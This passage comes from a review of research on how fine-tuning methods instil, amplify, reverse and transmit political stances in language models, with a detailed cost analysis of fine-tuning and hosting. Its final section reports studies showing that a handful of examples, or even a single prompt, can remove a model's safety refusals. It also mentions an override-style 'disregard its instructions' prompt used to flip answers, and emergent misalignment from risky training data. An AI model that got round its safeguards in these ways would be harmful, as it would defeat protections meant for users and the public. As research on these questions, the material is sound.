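For the second stage, Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets of paired answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with 60,908 pairs each. They compared DPO with two other methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. It then trains the language model to write answers that the separate model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. SimPO (simple preference optimization) resembles DPO but doesn't use a frozen copy of the model, and its training signal fades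 once the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one by a set margin.

They conclude that preference optimization does little to change the stances set during SFT. This holds fairly well for DPO on UltraFeedback, which raised support on abortion, immigration and climate action by at most 0.07, although the neutral share fell by 0.10 to 0.13. It holds less well for SimPO, which raised support for climate action by 0.27, compared with the 0.38 change that SFT produced on immigration.

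The changes are probably small because the two answers in a pair usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by having a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the chosen answer was always the supporting one, and in the other it was always the opposing one. The table shows how much the favoured stance gained in the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat.

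| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
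| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

DPO now moved stances much further than it had with the ordinary data, using about a sixth as many pairs. The contrast between the answers in each pair evidently mattered more than the number of examples.

Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards, but moves the model only partway towards a stance it doesn't lean towards. The death penalty results fit this, but on climate action, the preference pairs opposing it produced the larger shift. A model that already supports climate action has less room to move in that direction, so the size of a shift is an imperfect guide to how easily DPO caused it.

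The researchers attribute the small PPO shifts to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, so larger updates may also explain part of DPO's lead.

The ranking also changed with the starting model. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. These figures may be wrong, because the published tables give identical magnitudes for Llama and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen on all 11 topics. At least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

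### One set of survey answers, five training paths

Liu and colleagues controlled the mixture of opinions in the data more closely. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the OpinionQA questions on which the two groups' majorities disagree, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

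They used half of each set for training and wrote 25 rewordings of every training question, five of them paraphrases and 20 with synonyms swapped in. The party file had 2,500 examples from 100 distinct questions, the education file 1,950 from 78 and the religion file 1,300 from 52.

Each comparison used 11 versions of the file, with the first group's answer on 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. In the 70% Democratic version, 1,750 examples carry the Democrats' majority answer and 750 the Republicans'. Every pair in the DPO files contains both answers, and the mixture sets how often each group's answer is the chosen one. For GRPO, the mixture is the probability that the scoring rule rewards the first group's answer each time a prompt comes up.

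The models were the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Each went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used a balanced file, so the last stage usually started from a model without a strong lean.

The agreement score from the first section measures the result. Suppose a model trained on the 70% Democratic file gives the Democratic answer to 85 questions and the Republican answer to 15. Its agreement score is 85 / (85 + 15) = 0.85. The amplification score is the extra distance from even:

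amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5
amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

Here p is the first group's share of the file, so this model amplifies the imbalance by 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. It could amplify it by at most 0.30, since agreement cannot exceed 1. This maximum averages 0.25 across the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%.

The table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and the three comparisons between groups.

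| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +0.13 | −0.09 |

On the questions covered in training, SFT alone reached about 60% of the maximum possible amplification. The path that ended with GRPO after DPO produced the least amplification. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO concentrates the model's probability on so few answers that the replies GRPO samples are nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

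A model with a negative score on the other questions can still lean to one side on them. Agreement on those questions tracked the mix of answers in the training file between about 30% and 70% and then levelled off, so a file with 70% Democratic answers shifted the model's answers to unseen questions almost as far as one with 100%. Removing the last opposing examples may therefore do little to broaden the shift.

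How broadly the models shifted also depended on which groups were compared. On covered questions, all three comparisons moved the models roughly 30 to 37 points from equal agreement. On other questions, party and religion moved them 19 to 26 points, but education moved them only 9 to 14. This fits the idea that examples select a recognisable speaker, since a person's party probably predicts their other opinions better than their schooling does.

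### Why a model exaggerates its training file

Some of the amplification comes from how the test counts answers. A model that learned the 70% file perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. The test records only the most probable option, so this model would score 1.0, the same as a completely partisan model.

This also helps reconcile the result with Chen and colleagues' finding that a trained model is about as slanted as the file it was trained on. They calculated their score from the shares of left, neutral and right answers in written replies, not from the single most probable option.

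Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation with the full probabilities. Amplification fell on all five paths, with the largest drop under SFT, but it remained positive on covered questions. The order of the paths can therefore change with the measure, and SFT's amplification in the table is partly a result of counting rather than using the full probabilities.

In a second version of the experiment, the models wrote a short chain of reasoning before choosing an option, which removed most of the remaining gap between their agreement and the training mixture. A 70% mixture produced agreement of roughly 0.7. The models still learned the opinions, but the shift on questions outside the training file was weaker than without reasoning.

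Amplification persisted when the researchers updated all the parameters instead of a LoRA add-on, and when they started from models that already worked as assistants. It also persisted when they mixed in general task data, much as slanted examples still worked at a ratio of 1:50 in the study by Chen and colleagues.

### Training an opinion back out

To test whether more training could remove a lean, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each of the 11 party mixtures. The resulting models had Democratic agreement between 0.00 and 0.99. The team then trained each model further on each mixture separately and looked for the mixture that brought agreement back to 0.5.

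A second round of SFT always shifted the model's lean to match the new data. For all 11 starting models, agreement crossed 0.5 when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic, and the same was true of Qwen and OLMo. DPO preserved much more of the original lean, and DPO on a balanced dataset left the models close to where they began. The fully Republican model still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic choices, was roughly neutral with 70%, and leaned Democratic with 80%.

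The two loss functions explain the difference. SFT on a balanced file has its lowest loss when both answers are equally likely, whatever the model believed before. DPO measures change from a frozen copy, and here the frozen copy already has the lean. Let Δ be the change in the log-odds of the Democratic answer relative to the Republican one, and p the share of pairs that favour the Democratic answer. The loss is lowest when

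σ(βΔ) = p, which gives Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

For a balanced file, p is 0.5 and Δ is 0, so the ideal result is no change. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1. At p = 0.6, Δ is about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of the Democratic answer by 57. At p = 0.7, Δ is about 8.5, which multiplies them by roughly 4,800. If the Republican answer starts out 1,000 times as likely, a 70% file is enough to reverse the lean but a 60% file is not. These starting odds are hypothetical and real training stops short of the ideal, but the calculation shows why reversing a stronger lean takes a larger opposing majority in the file.

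GRPO was less effective at reversing a model's leaning. When Liu and colleagues applied it to the fully Republican model, the model still leaned Republican under every mixture, even when they rewarded only Democratic answers. This is probably because all eight sampled replies chose the Republican option and so received the same score. The fully Democratic model moved only as far as neutral, and only when at least 80% of the rewards went to Republican answers.

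Training paths that combined DPO and GRPO failed most often. With GRPO last, no mixture produced equal agreement for 4 of the 11 Llama starting models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models. With DPO last, the counts were 3, 7 and 0, so the effect of the order varied between models. The earlier stages in these runs also used the original slanted mixture, which strengthened the lean that the last stage had to remove.

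SFT's advantage may come partly from its learning rate, which was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, because larger steps make it easier to overwrite earlier training. These settings are plausible for each method, so the comparison is useful in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss function. The published reversal curves also cover only the party questions used in training, so they do not show whether a lean that has spread to other subjects is as easy to reverse.

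### Two models with the same score can differ in stability

A model brought back to even, or past it, may still react differently from one that never had the original lean. Liu and colleagues tested this on 297 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different training histories. They tried to push each version towards the group it agreed with less, in five ways:

- suggesting the opposing answer in the prompt, for example as what most people say;
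- telling the model to disregard its instructions and give that answer;
- activation steering;
- removing half of the last training stage's update to the parameters;
- fine-tuning on 40 examples with the opposing group's answers to other questions.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model switched from its own group's answer to the opposing one. If a model gave the Democratic answer to 80 questions and changed 20 of them, its flip rate is 0.25. The table covers versions that went through two training stages and ended up leaning Democratic.

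| Lean after the first stage | Suggestion | Disregard instructions | Steering | Half of last update removed | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Democratic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Republican | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Prompts moved the models that started out neutral much more than the others. One likely reason is that SFT on a balanced file leaves the model with nearly equal probabilities for the options, so a small shift in those probabilities can change its choice.

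The models turned from Republican to Democratic resisted prompts best and were the easiest to turn back by changing their parameters. The ease of turning them back is partly an artifact of the test, because removing half of an update that reversed a lean should restore some of the old lean. The 40 examples are a fairer test. After two stages the difference was modest, at 0.37 against 0.26, but after three stages the examples flipped 83% of the answers in reversed models and 28% in models that had always leaned Democratic.

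The last column also shows that forty examples, on questions other than those in the test, changed about a quarter of the answers, even in models that had leaned one way throughout. Prompts and steering had less consistent effects across model families. Qwen followed suggestions more often than Llama or OLMo, and the pattern for steering also varied by family.

### Passing a lean to another model

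A lean can also spread to models that never saw the opinion data through distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama models that leaned opposite ways. In the party comparison, Democratic agreement was about 0.70 to 0.77 in one model and 0.22 to 0.26 in the other. Each model answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets: commonsense puzzles, general knowledge or school mathematics. The training files contained no opinion questions.

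The researchers trained three small base models, the students, on these answers and tested their opinions. They subtracted the agreement score of the student trained by one teacher from that of the student trained by the other. They broke the results down by training path, group comparison, student model and question set, one at a time, and the gap was positive in every category. It also appeared on opinion questions not covered in the teachers' training. Two of the three students came from different model families than their teachers.

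Shared answer labels cannot fully explain how the students picked up the teachers' opinions. The teachers learned their opinions by picking numbered options, and the commonsense puzzles also used numbered options, but the mathematics answers were free text and still passed on the lean. The students also learned the opinions without learning much about the tasks. Their accuracy on the puzzles stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

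The gap was largest when the teacher was trained with SFT and then GRPO, and smallest with SFT and then DPO. A developer who uses a customised model to label data for another product may therefore need to test the second model's opinions as well.

### Repeated reversals

The survey experiments reversed a lean once. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested repeated reversals, using emergent misalignment. They started with 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer, and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and in a second run on safe, then risky, then safe ones. After every 25 updates, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a judge model counted the misaligned answers.

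Training on risky data quickly raised misalignment, and only 40 safe examples then sharply reduced it. A second round of risky data had little effect, so the safe training initially seemed to have made the model immune.

The cause was the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the risky data misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The model may have learned to link long answers with safe advice and short ones with risky advice. If it then answered the eight test questions at length, the effect of the risky training would not have shown. Rao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and eight questions to one base model are a narrow basis for a general claim. Still, the result is a good reason to match the length and style of any two training files before comparing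 their effects.

Earlier work had reported an abrupt turn in the LoRA parameters when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of the change inside the model, but they found turns and oscillations throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse, and these did not correspond to its behaviour.

### Whether reversal restores the original model

The flip rates suggest that a behaviour score does not fully capture what training has changed, since models with the same agreement score respond differently depending on their history. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this more directly by training models on one dataset, then training them in the opposite direction until their behaviour scores return to the starting value. It then measures the per-token probability that the models assign to the first dataset. On every task and in all three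 repetitions, this probability stayed above the base model's, and it was generally higher the longer the first stage had lasted. This complicates the idea of elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to slide back towards its pretraining.

The remaining trace may not be an opinion. Training on a file also teaches the model its vocabulary, format and subjects, and the model could keep those after its answers have returned to normal. The measurement shows that the model retains something from the first file, but not that the old stance would return under pressure.

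*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar result for a change written directly into a model's parameters. Fine-tuning could restore much of the earlier behaviour while leaving the edit largely in place. Along the edited direction, the changes from fine-tuning were nearly at right angles to the pattern that would have undone the edit (a cosine of about 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction), so the old behaviour must have returned by some means other than reversing the edit.

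Further training can thus restore a model's original answers without returning the model to its original state. The reliable way to recover the original model is to keep a copy. LoRA makes this simple because it leaves the original parameters frozen, so removing the added ones recovers the original model exactly.

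## What a value fine-tune costs in computing, labour and hosting

At late-2026 prices, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 examples costs about 14 cents. Writing the examples, testing the trained model and hosting it for users usually cost much more. Several of the experiments above used OpenAI's models, but OpenAI no longer sells fine-tuning to new customers.

### The training bill

Most services that fine-tune a model for a customer charge for each token the model trains on:

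training bill = examples × tokens per example × epochs × price per token

The number of trained tokens includes both prompts and answers, multiplied by the number of epochs. Two hundred examples of 400 tokens each (roughly 300 words) over four epochs come to 200 × 400 × 4 = 320,000 trained tokens.

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a rate of $0.44 per million tokens for training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The 200 examples come to 0.32 million training tokens, so they cost 14 cents. With the same length and number of epochs, 5,000 examples make 8 million tokens and cost $3.52. Training on 12,000 examples, the number of transcripts used for each persona in *Open Character Training*, costs $8.45.

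The price depends far more on the model than on the file. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists training for GPT-4.1 at $25 per million tokens, 57 times the rate for Qwen3-8B. At the GPT-4.1 rate, the three files would cost $8, $200 and $480.

Real training files for value fine-tuning are often shorter than this. Graham and colleagues published the number of tokens they trained GPT-4.1 on, and the table shows the dollar cost at OpenAI's list price.

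| Training file | Examples | Trained tokens per model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, conservative or progressive fan | 100 | 19,402 | $0.49 |
| Workplace advice | 50 | 28,124 | $0.70 |
| Business and finance | 62 | 38,984 | $0.97 |
| Economics | 200 | 183,130 | $4.58 |
| Economics, mixed with generic examples | 400 | 447,746 | $11.19 |

The token counts appear to include all four epochs, since the music remarks are only a sentence or two long. If they don't, the bills would be four times as large. Either way, training on the conservative music fan's remarks cost less than $2, and it moved GPT-4.1's views on ten other subjects about as far as training on the economics files did.

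Commercial guides quote higher figures because they assume more training text. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, describes a small job as 50 million tokens, which costs $22 on Qwen3-8B. Very few value experiments so far have used that much text.

Cost also depends on the training method. A DPO pair can cost four times as much as one SFT example, because it contains two answers and training runs both the model and its frozen copy over each. GRPO costs even more. If the model writes eight 400-token replies to a prompt, it generates 3,200 tokens at Tinker's sampling rate of $0.60 per million, then trains on them at $0.44 per million. That is about a third of a cent per prompt, roughly 19 times the cost of one pass over a 400-token SFT example. The difference is trivial for An and Du's 119 dilemmas but would matter for a large model and thousands of prompts.

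### What LoRA trains

LoRA, which many of these projects used, reduces the memory that training needs. A language model's layers consist largely of matrices, grids of numbers that transform the model's internal representation of the text. Call one such matrix W and its input x. Ordinary training can change every number in W. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

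output = Wx + s × B(Ax)

A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands them back to full width. The number r is called the rank, and s is a scaling constant. Training changes only A and B, which together are called an adapter. B normally starts at zero, so the model's answers are unchanged when training begins.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size for an 8-billion-parameter model, it holds 16,777,216 parameters. Graham and colleagues used rank 64, as did Maiya and colleagues. At that rank, A and B each hold 64 × 4,096 parameters, for a total of 524,288, or 3.1% as many as W.

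LoRA saves more memory than this layer's parameter count alone suggests. For each parameter being trained, a GPU typically holds the parameter, its latest correction, and two running averages that set the size of the next step. These take four bytes each, or 16 in total. A frozen parameter takes only two bytes. Training all of W would therefore take about 268 megabytes, while LoRA takes 42, with 34 for the frozen matrix and 8 for the adapter.

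By the same arithmetic, a whole model of 12 billion parameters needs 192 gigabytes for full training and about 30 for LoRA, plus working memory in both cases. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes. LoRA training therefore fits on one GPU, whereas full training would need several GPUs or a more compact way of storing the numbers.

LoRA saves less computation than memory, because training still runs the text forward and backward through the entire model. Huynh reports that a Hugging Face team matched full fine-tuning with a well-configured LoRA run that used about two-thirds as much computation. Huynh also cites a Thinking Machines finding that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the adapter covers all layers and has enough parameters to absorb the information in the dataset. A few hundred opinions contain far less information than such an adapter can absorb.

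LoRA can match full fine-tuning on the training task and still have different side effects. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, LoRA caused more misalignment than full fine-tuning. A developer who chooses LoRA to save money should still test how far the change spreads beyond the training task.

### Sixteen adapters in 78 minutes

Graham and colleagues also recorded the computing time for their smaller model, Gemma-3 12B. They trained 12 adapters for the main experiments and four more to test different settings, all on a single H100. The 16 runs took about 1.3 GPU-hours in total, or just under five minutes each.

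Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the new rate, the 1.3 hours needed for all 16 adapters cost $5.85, or 37 cents per adapter. The consultancy IntuitionLabs lists lower rates of $3.29 at RunPod and $3.99 at Lambda, and Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites a market median of about $3.39. Amazon lists an H100 machine with eight GPUs at $55.04 an hour, so a researcher who used only one of them would pay about $72 for 1.3 hours.

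GPU rental rates have risen during 2026. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites Silicon Data figures that put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35% rise since January, using a different data provider. The increase hardly matters for a value fine-tune, because an adapter would cost only 73 cents even if the Nebius rate doubled.

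The 1.3 hours cover training alone. A GPU rented by the hour also costs money while someone installs software, downloads the model and fixes errors. One hour of this work at $4.50 costs as much as training 12 adapters.

Training for less time would have saved money but weakened the effect somewhat. When Graham and colleagues cut the two economics runs from eight epochs to four, which halves the computing, the models kept 84% to 90% of their shift in open-ended answers. In the forced-choice test, the right-leaning model kept only about 70%. A full run cost 37 cents, so few people would have a reason to shorten it.

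Huynh compares the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented GPU and on Tinker. An older A100 GPU at $1.30 an hour can process about 14 million training tokens an hour, or 9 cents per million tokens, compared with 44 cents on Tinker. The estimate assumes working code and a busy GPU, and Huynh writes for Beam, a company that rents out GPUs. Huynh estimates that Tinker is usually cheaper when a rented GPU would be busy less than 40% to 50% of the time. Training on one small file would cost pennies either way, so convenience is a better basis for the choice.

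### Who can still buy fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Graham and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, on a timetable set out in its *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026 the company stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with it. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

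Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both Rozado and Chen et al. trained, on 23 October 2026. The newest models on OpenAI's fine-tuning price list date from April 2025, so even customers who can still fine-tune models cannot fine-tune its current ones.

Large companies have other options. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini for current customers of its Foundry platform (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). According to the software company Tessl (2026), Google's cloud still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon's offers it for Claude.

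Anyone else will mostly work with open-weight models. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, at rank 32 by default. Huynh explains that training only adapters keeps the service cheap because one copy of the base model in memory can serve many customers at once. New users get $150 in free credit and can download the finished adapter to run elsewhere. Storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month, and a rank-64 adapter for a 12-billion-parameter model should take up less than a gigabyte.

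Tinker retires models too, and in June 2026 it dropped the ones it had launched with eight months earlier, including Llama-3.1-8B, which Maiya, Liu and Dickerson and their colleagues all used. Retirement is less serious for an open-weight model, since anyone who has the parameters can continue on a rented GPU. GPT-4.1's parameters are not public, so when OpenAI stops accepting jobs, outside researchers will no longer be able to repeat Graham and colleagues' main experiment on it.

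Content rules have been less of an obstacle than access. Graham and colleagues say their training files pass the provider's screening for harmful material, and warn that someone could deliberately design such files to shift a model. An academic paragraph in favour of low capital taxes contains none of the material this screening looks for.

### How the bill grows with model size

Managed services also let people train very large models that they could not train on their own hardware. When Tinker opened to the general public in December 2025, it had added Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The largest model it now offers, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, has 2.8 trillion.

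The table shows Tinker's price for a range of models and the cost for the three example files, assuming 400 tokens per example and four epochs.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Price per million tokens | 200 examples | 5,000 examples | 12,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.396 | $0.13 | $3.17 | $7.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $0.14 | $3.52 | $8.45 |
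| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.103 | $1.31 | $32.82 | $78.78 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $4.84 | $1.55 | $38.72 | $92.93 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $5.61 | $1.80 | $44.88 | $107.71 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $14.58 | $4.67 | $116.64 | $279.94 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $10.24 | $256.00 | $614.40 |

Most of the large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Thinking Machines bases its prices on the number of parameters in use, so training the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 costs only slightly more than training a model that has 27 billion parameters and uses all of them.

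Training prices also rise with the length of text a model version accepts. Kimi-K2.6, for example, costs $4.84 with a limit of 32,000 tokens and $15.40 with 128,000. This is one reason GLM-5.3 costs more than twice as much as Inkling, although the two use about the same number of parameters per token. Tinker offers GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro only in versions that take up to 256,000 tokens, so someone training either model on 400-token opinions pays for capacity they will not use.

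The price rises about 80-fold across the table. Training the largest model on 200 examples still costs about as much as lunch, but nobody has published a test of whether 200 examples shift the values of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model as much as they shifted GPT-4.1's.

### Writing the examples

Most of the projects so far had a model write their data, which is cheap but often costs more than the training. OpenAI charges $12 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced model. At that price, 200 examples of 400 tokens would cost about $1 to generate, 5,000 about $24 and 12,000 about $58. The flagship GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million, would bring the cost of 12,000 examples to $240. Generating the 12,000 examples with Terra costs almost seven times as much as training a small model such as Qwen3-8B on them.

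Human writing costs far more than training. If a professional earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour for each answer, including planning and revision, the 80 answers that Solaiman and Dennison used would cost $2,000, a set of 200 would cost $5,000, and 5,000 would cost $125,000. No plausible change to the assumed rate or time would bring the cost close to that of training. Costs in this field, including the $300 of computing behind RightWingGPT, are low partly because a model is used to generate many more examples from a small amount of human writing.

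Someone still has to decide what the examples should express and check that they do. Neither Maiya and colleagues nor Graham and colleagues reported how many hours this took them. At one minute per example, checking 200 examples would take about three hours and checking 12,000 would take 200 hours, so a developer who wants every example checked has a good reason to keep the dataset small.

### R1 1776

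Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, described a commercial project in unusual detail in its 2025 announcement, *Open-sourcing R1 1776*. It wanted to use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, but the model avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors or repeated the official line on them. Perplexity trained it further to answer questions about them factually.

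Human experts identified about 300 censored topics. The company used these to build a classifier, a program that recognises questions on such topics in several languages. It ran the classifier over its users' queries to find about 40,000 suitable prompts, then collected factual answers to them with valid reasoning. It also assembled more than 1,000 test questions, had human annotators and judge models score the model's answers, and checked that its mathematics and reasoning had not got worse.

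Perplexity did not publish what any of this cost, but computing and labour can be roughly compared. If each example were 1,500 tokens long, one pass over 40,000 of them would be 60 million tokens. Tinker charged $3.72 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model of the same size, so the pass would cost $223. Perplexity used its own training set-up and may have updated all the parameters, so it probably paid much more. For labour, a person who spent one minute on each of the 40,000 answers would need 667 hours, which would cost $20,000 at $30 an hour, excluding the experts, the classifier and the testing.

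Perplexity needed 40,000 prompts partly because it wanted reliable behaviour on hundreds of specific topics in several languages. A researcher who only wants to show that a model's average lean has moved can use 200 prompts.

### Failed runs and testing

The formula gives the price of one successful run, but few projects succeed on the first attempt. Huynh cites a tutorial in which someone trained Qwen3-8B on 7,244 examples over four epochs, using about $25 of credit in three hours, including failed attempts. If the examples averaged 400 tokens, one clean run would have cost less than $5 at the price then charged. Huynh does not give their length, so a clean run may have cost more and the failures may account for less of the $25. Huynh also warns against treating one anecdote as a benchmark.

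Graham and colleagues kept fuller records. Training their 22 published GPT-4.1 models used 3.16 million tokens, or about $79 at OpenAI's price. Testing used 198.7 million tokens, 63 times as many, because each model had to answer hundreds of questions several times and a judge model had to read every answer. Testing would cost about $570 at GPT-4.1's ordinary rates, or about $850 at the higher rates for fine-tuned models, which is 7 to 11 times the cost of training.

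Graham and colleagues state that most of the project's OpenAI tokens went to abandoned development work with preliminary models and earlier versions of the datasets. If that work had the same mix of training and testing as the published runs, the whole project cost at least $1,300. That is cheap for a piece of research, but it is about 280 times the $4.58 it cost to train one economics model.

Persona tests are larger still. The trait-preference test of Maiya and colleagues uses 25,000 judged replies, and they ran it with three versions of the instructions. If the judge reads 500 tokens per reply, one test costs $25 at GPT-4.1's input price of $2 per million tokens. Testing 11 personas in three models with all three versions would cost about $2,500, excluding tests of the original models and the cost of generating the replies. Maiya and colleagues used an open-weight model as the judge, so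 their bill was probably different.

One cheaper test is to ask the 159 forced-choice questions ten times each. At about 100 tokens per question, this would cost roughly 3 cents on Qwen3-8B, with no judge fees. But a developer who uses only this test learns little about how the model will talk to people.

### Keeping the model running

A trained adapter is a file that works only with a copy of the base model loaded in a computer's memory. The simplest arrangement is a hosted service that charges by the token. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, against $2 and $8 for the ordinary one. A small organisation whose assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, with 500 tokens of input and 300 of output each, would pay about $153 a month, $51 more than for the untuned model. The first month of use would cost 33 times as much as training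 the assistant on the economics file.

Renting an H100 around the clock costs $108 a day at the Nebius rate, or $3,240 over 30 days, which is more than 500 times what all 16 Gemma adapters cost to train. At the prices above, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would cost the same at about 21,000 questions a day, so a dedicated GPU is poor value for a lightly used assistant. Huynh recommends hosting that shuts the GPU down between requests.

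People can run small models without renting hardware. At half a byte per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes, which many home computers can hold.

For the largest models, hosting is the main cost. Training charges depend on the parameters in use, but a host has to keep all of them in memory. Even at half a byte each, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 H100s. A realistic minimum would be three machines with eight GPUs each, at about $78,000 a month at the Nebius rate, whereas training the model on 200 examples costs $10. A provider could spread the hosting cost across customers by keeping one copy of the model in memory and swapping their adapters in and out, but such services do not cover every model. Thinking Machines' hosted inference is still in beta and covers only three of its own models.

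### What limits a hobbyist, a research group and a company

A hobbyist's constraint is the time it takes to read enough answers to tell whether the training worked and what else it changed. Tinker's free credit would pay for about a thousand training runs of 200 examples each on Qwen3-8B, and the finished model can run at home. A hobbyist can afford to fine-tune the largest models but not to keep them running, and newcomers can no longer fine-tune OpenAI's models.

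For a research group, testing takes most of the computing budget. Every additional model, subject or repetition multiplies the number of answers to judge, which probably helps explain why several of the studies above trained each model only once and used a single dataset size. The cost of training doesn't explain it, since repeating a five-minute run ten times would cost less than $4. Groups working on closed models also depend on the provider to keep the model available.

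A company has to pay for people to decide what the model should express, for checks on the data and the model's answers, and for hosting as long as customers use the product. It may also have to repeat part of the work whenever a provider retires the base model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models. Retraining on the same file would cost a few dollars, but the new model may respond differently to it, as Gemma and GPT-4.1 did, so the company would need to repeat its tests. An open-weight model avoids forced retirement, but the company has to host the model itself or find someone else to do it.

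## How the cost compares with removing refusals

Developers also use post-training to teach a chat model to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and further training can weaken or remove these refusals. Security researchers have measured how little training this takes, because anyone who can fine-tune a model might try it. Their results range from a single prompt to about 1,000 examples. Removing refusals takes far fewer examples than instilling a full character, but the difference is much smaller for a political lean.

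### Published costs of removing refusals

In the best-known result, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with 10 examples for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They also found that ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards, though less. A 2024 study removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

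The 2026 results cover many more models. In January, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* that training on 1,000 harmless examples substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI. In February, Microsoft reported that training on a single prompt was enough to do the same to each of the 15 open-weight models it tested. These models had 7 to 20 billion parameters and came from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families.

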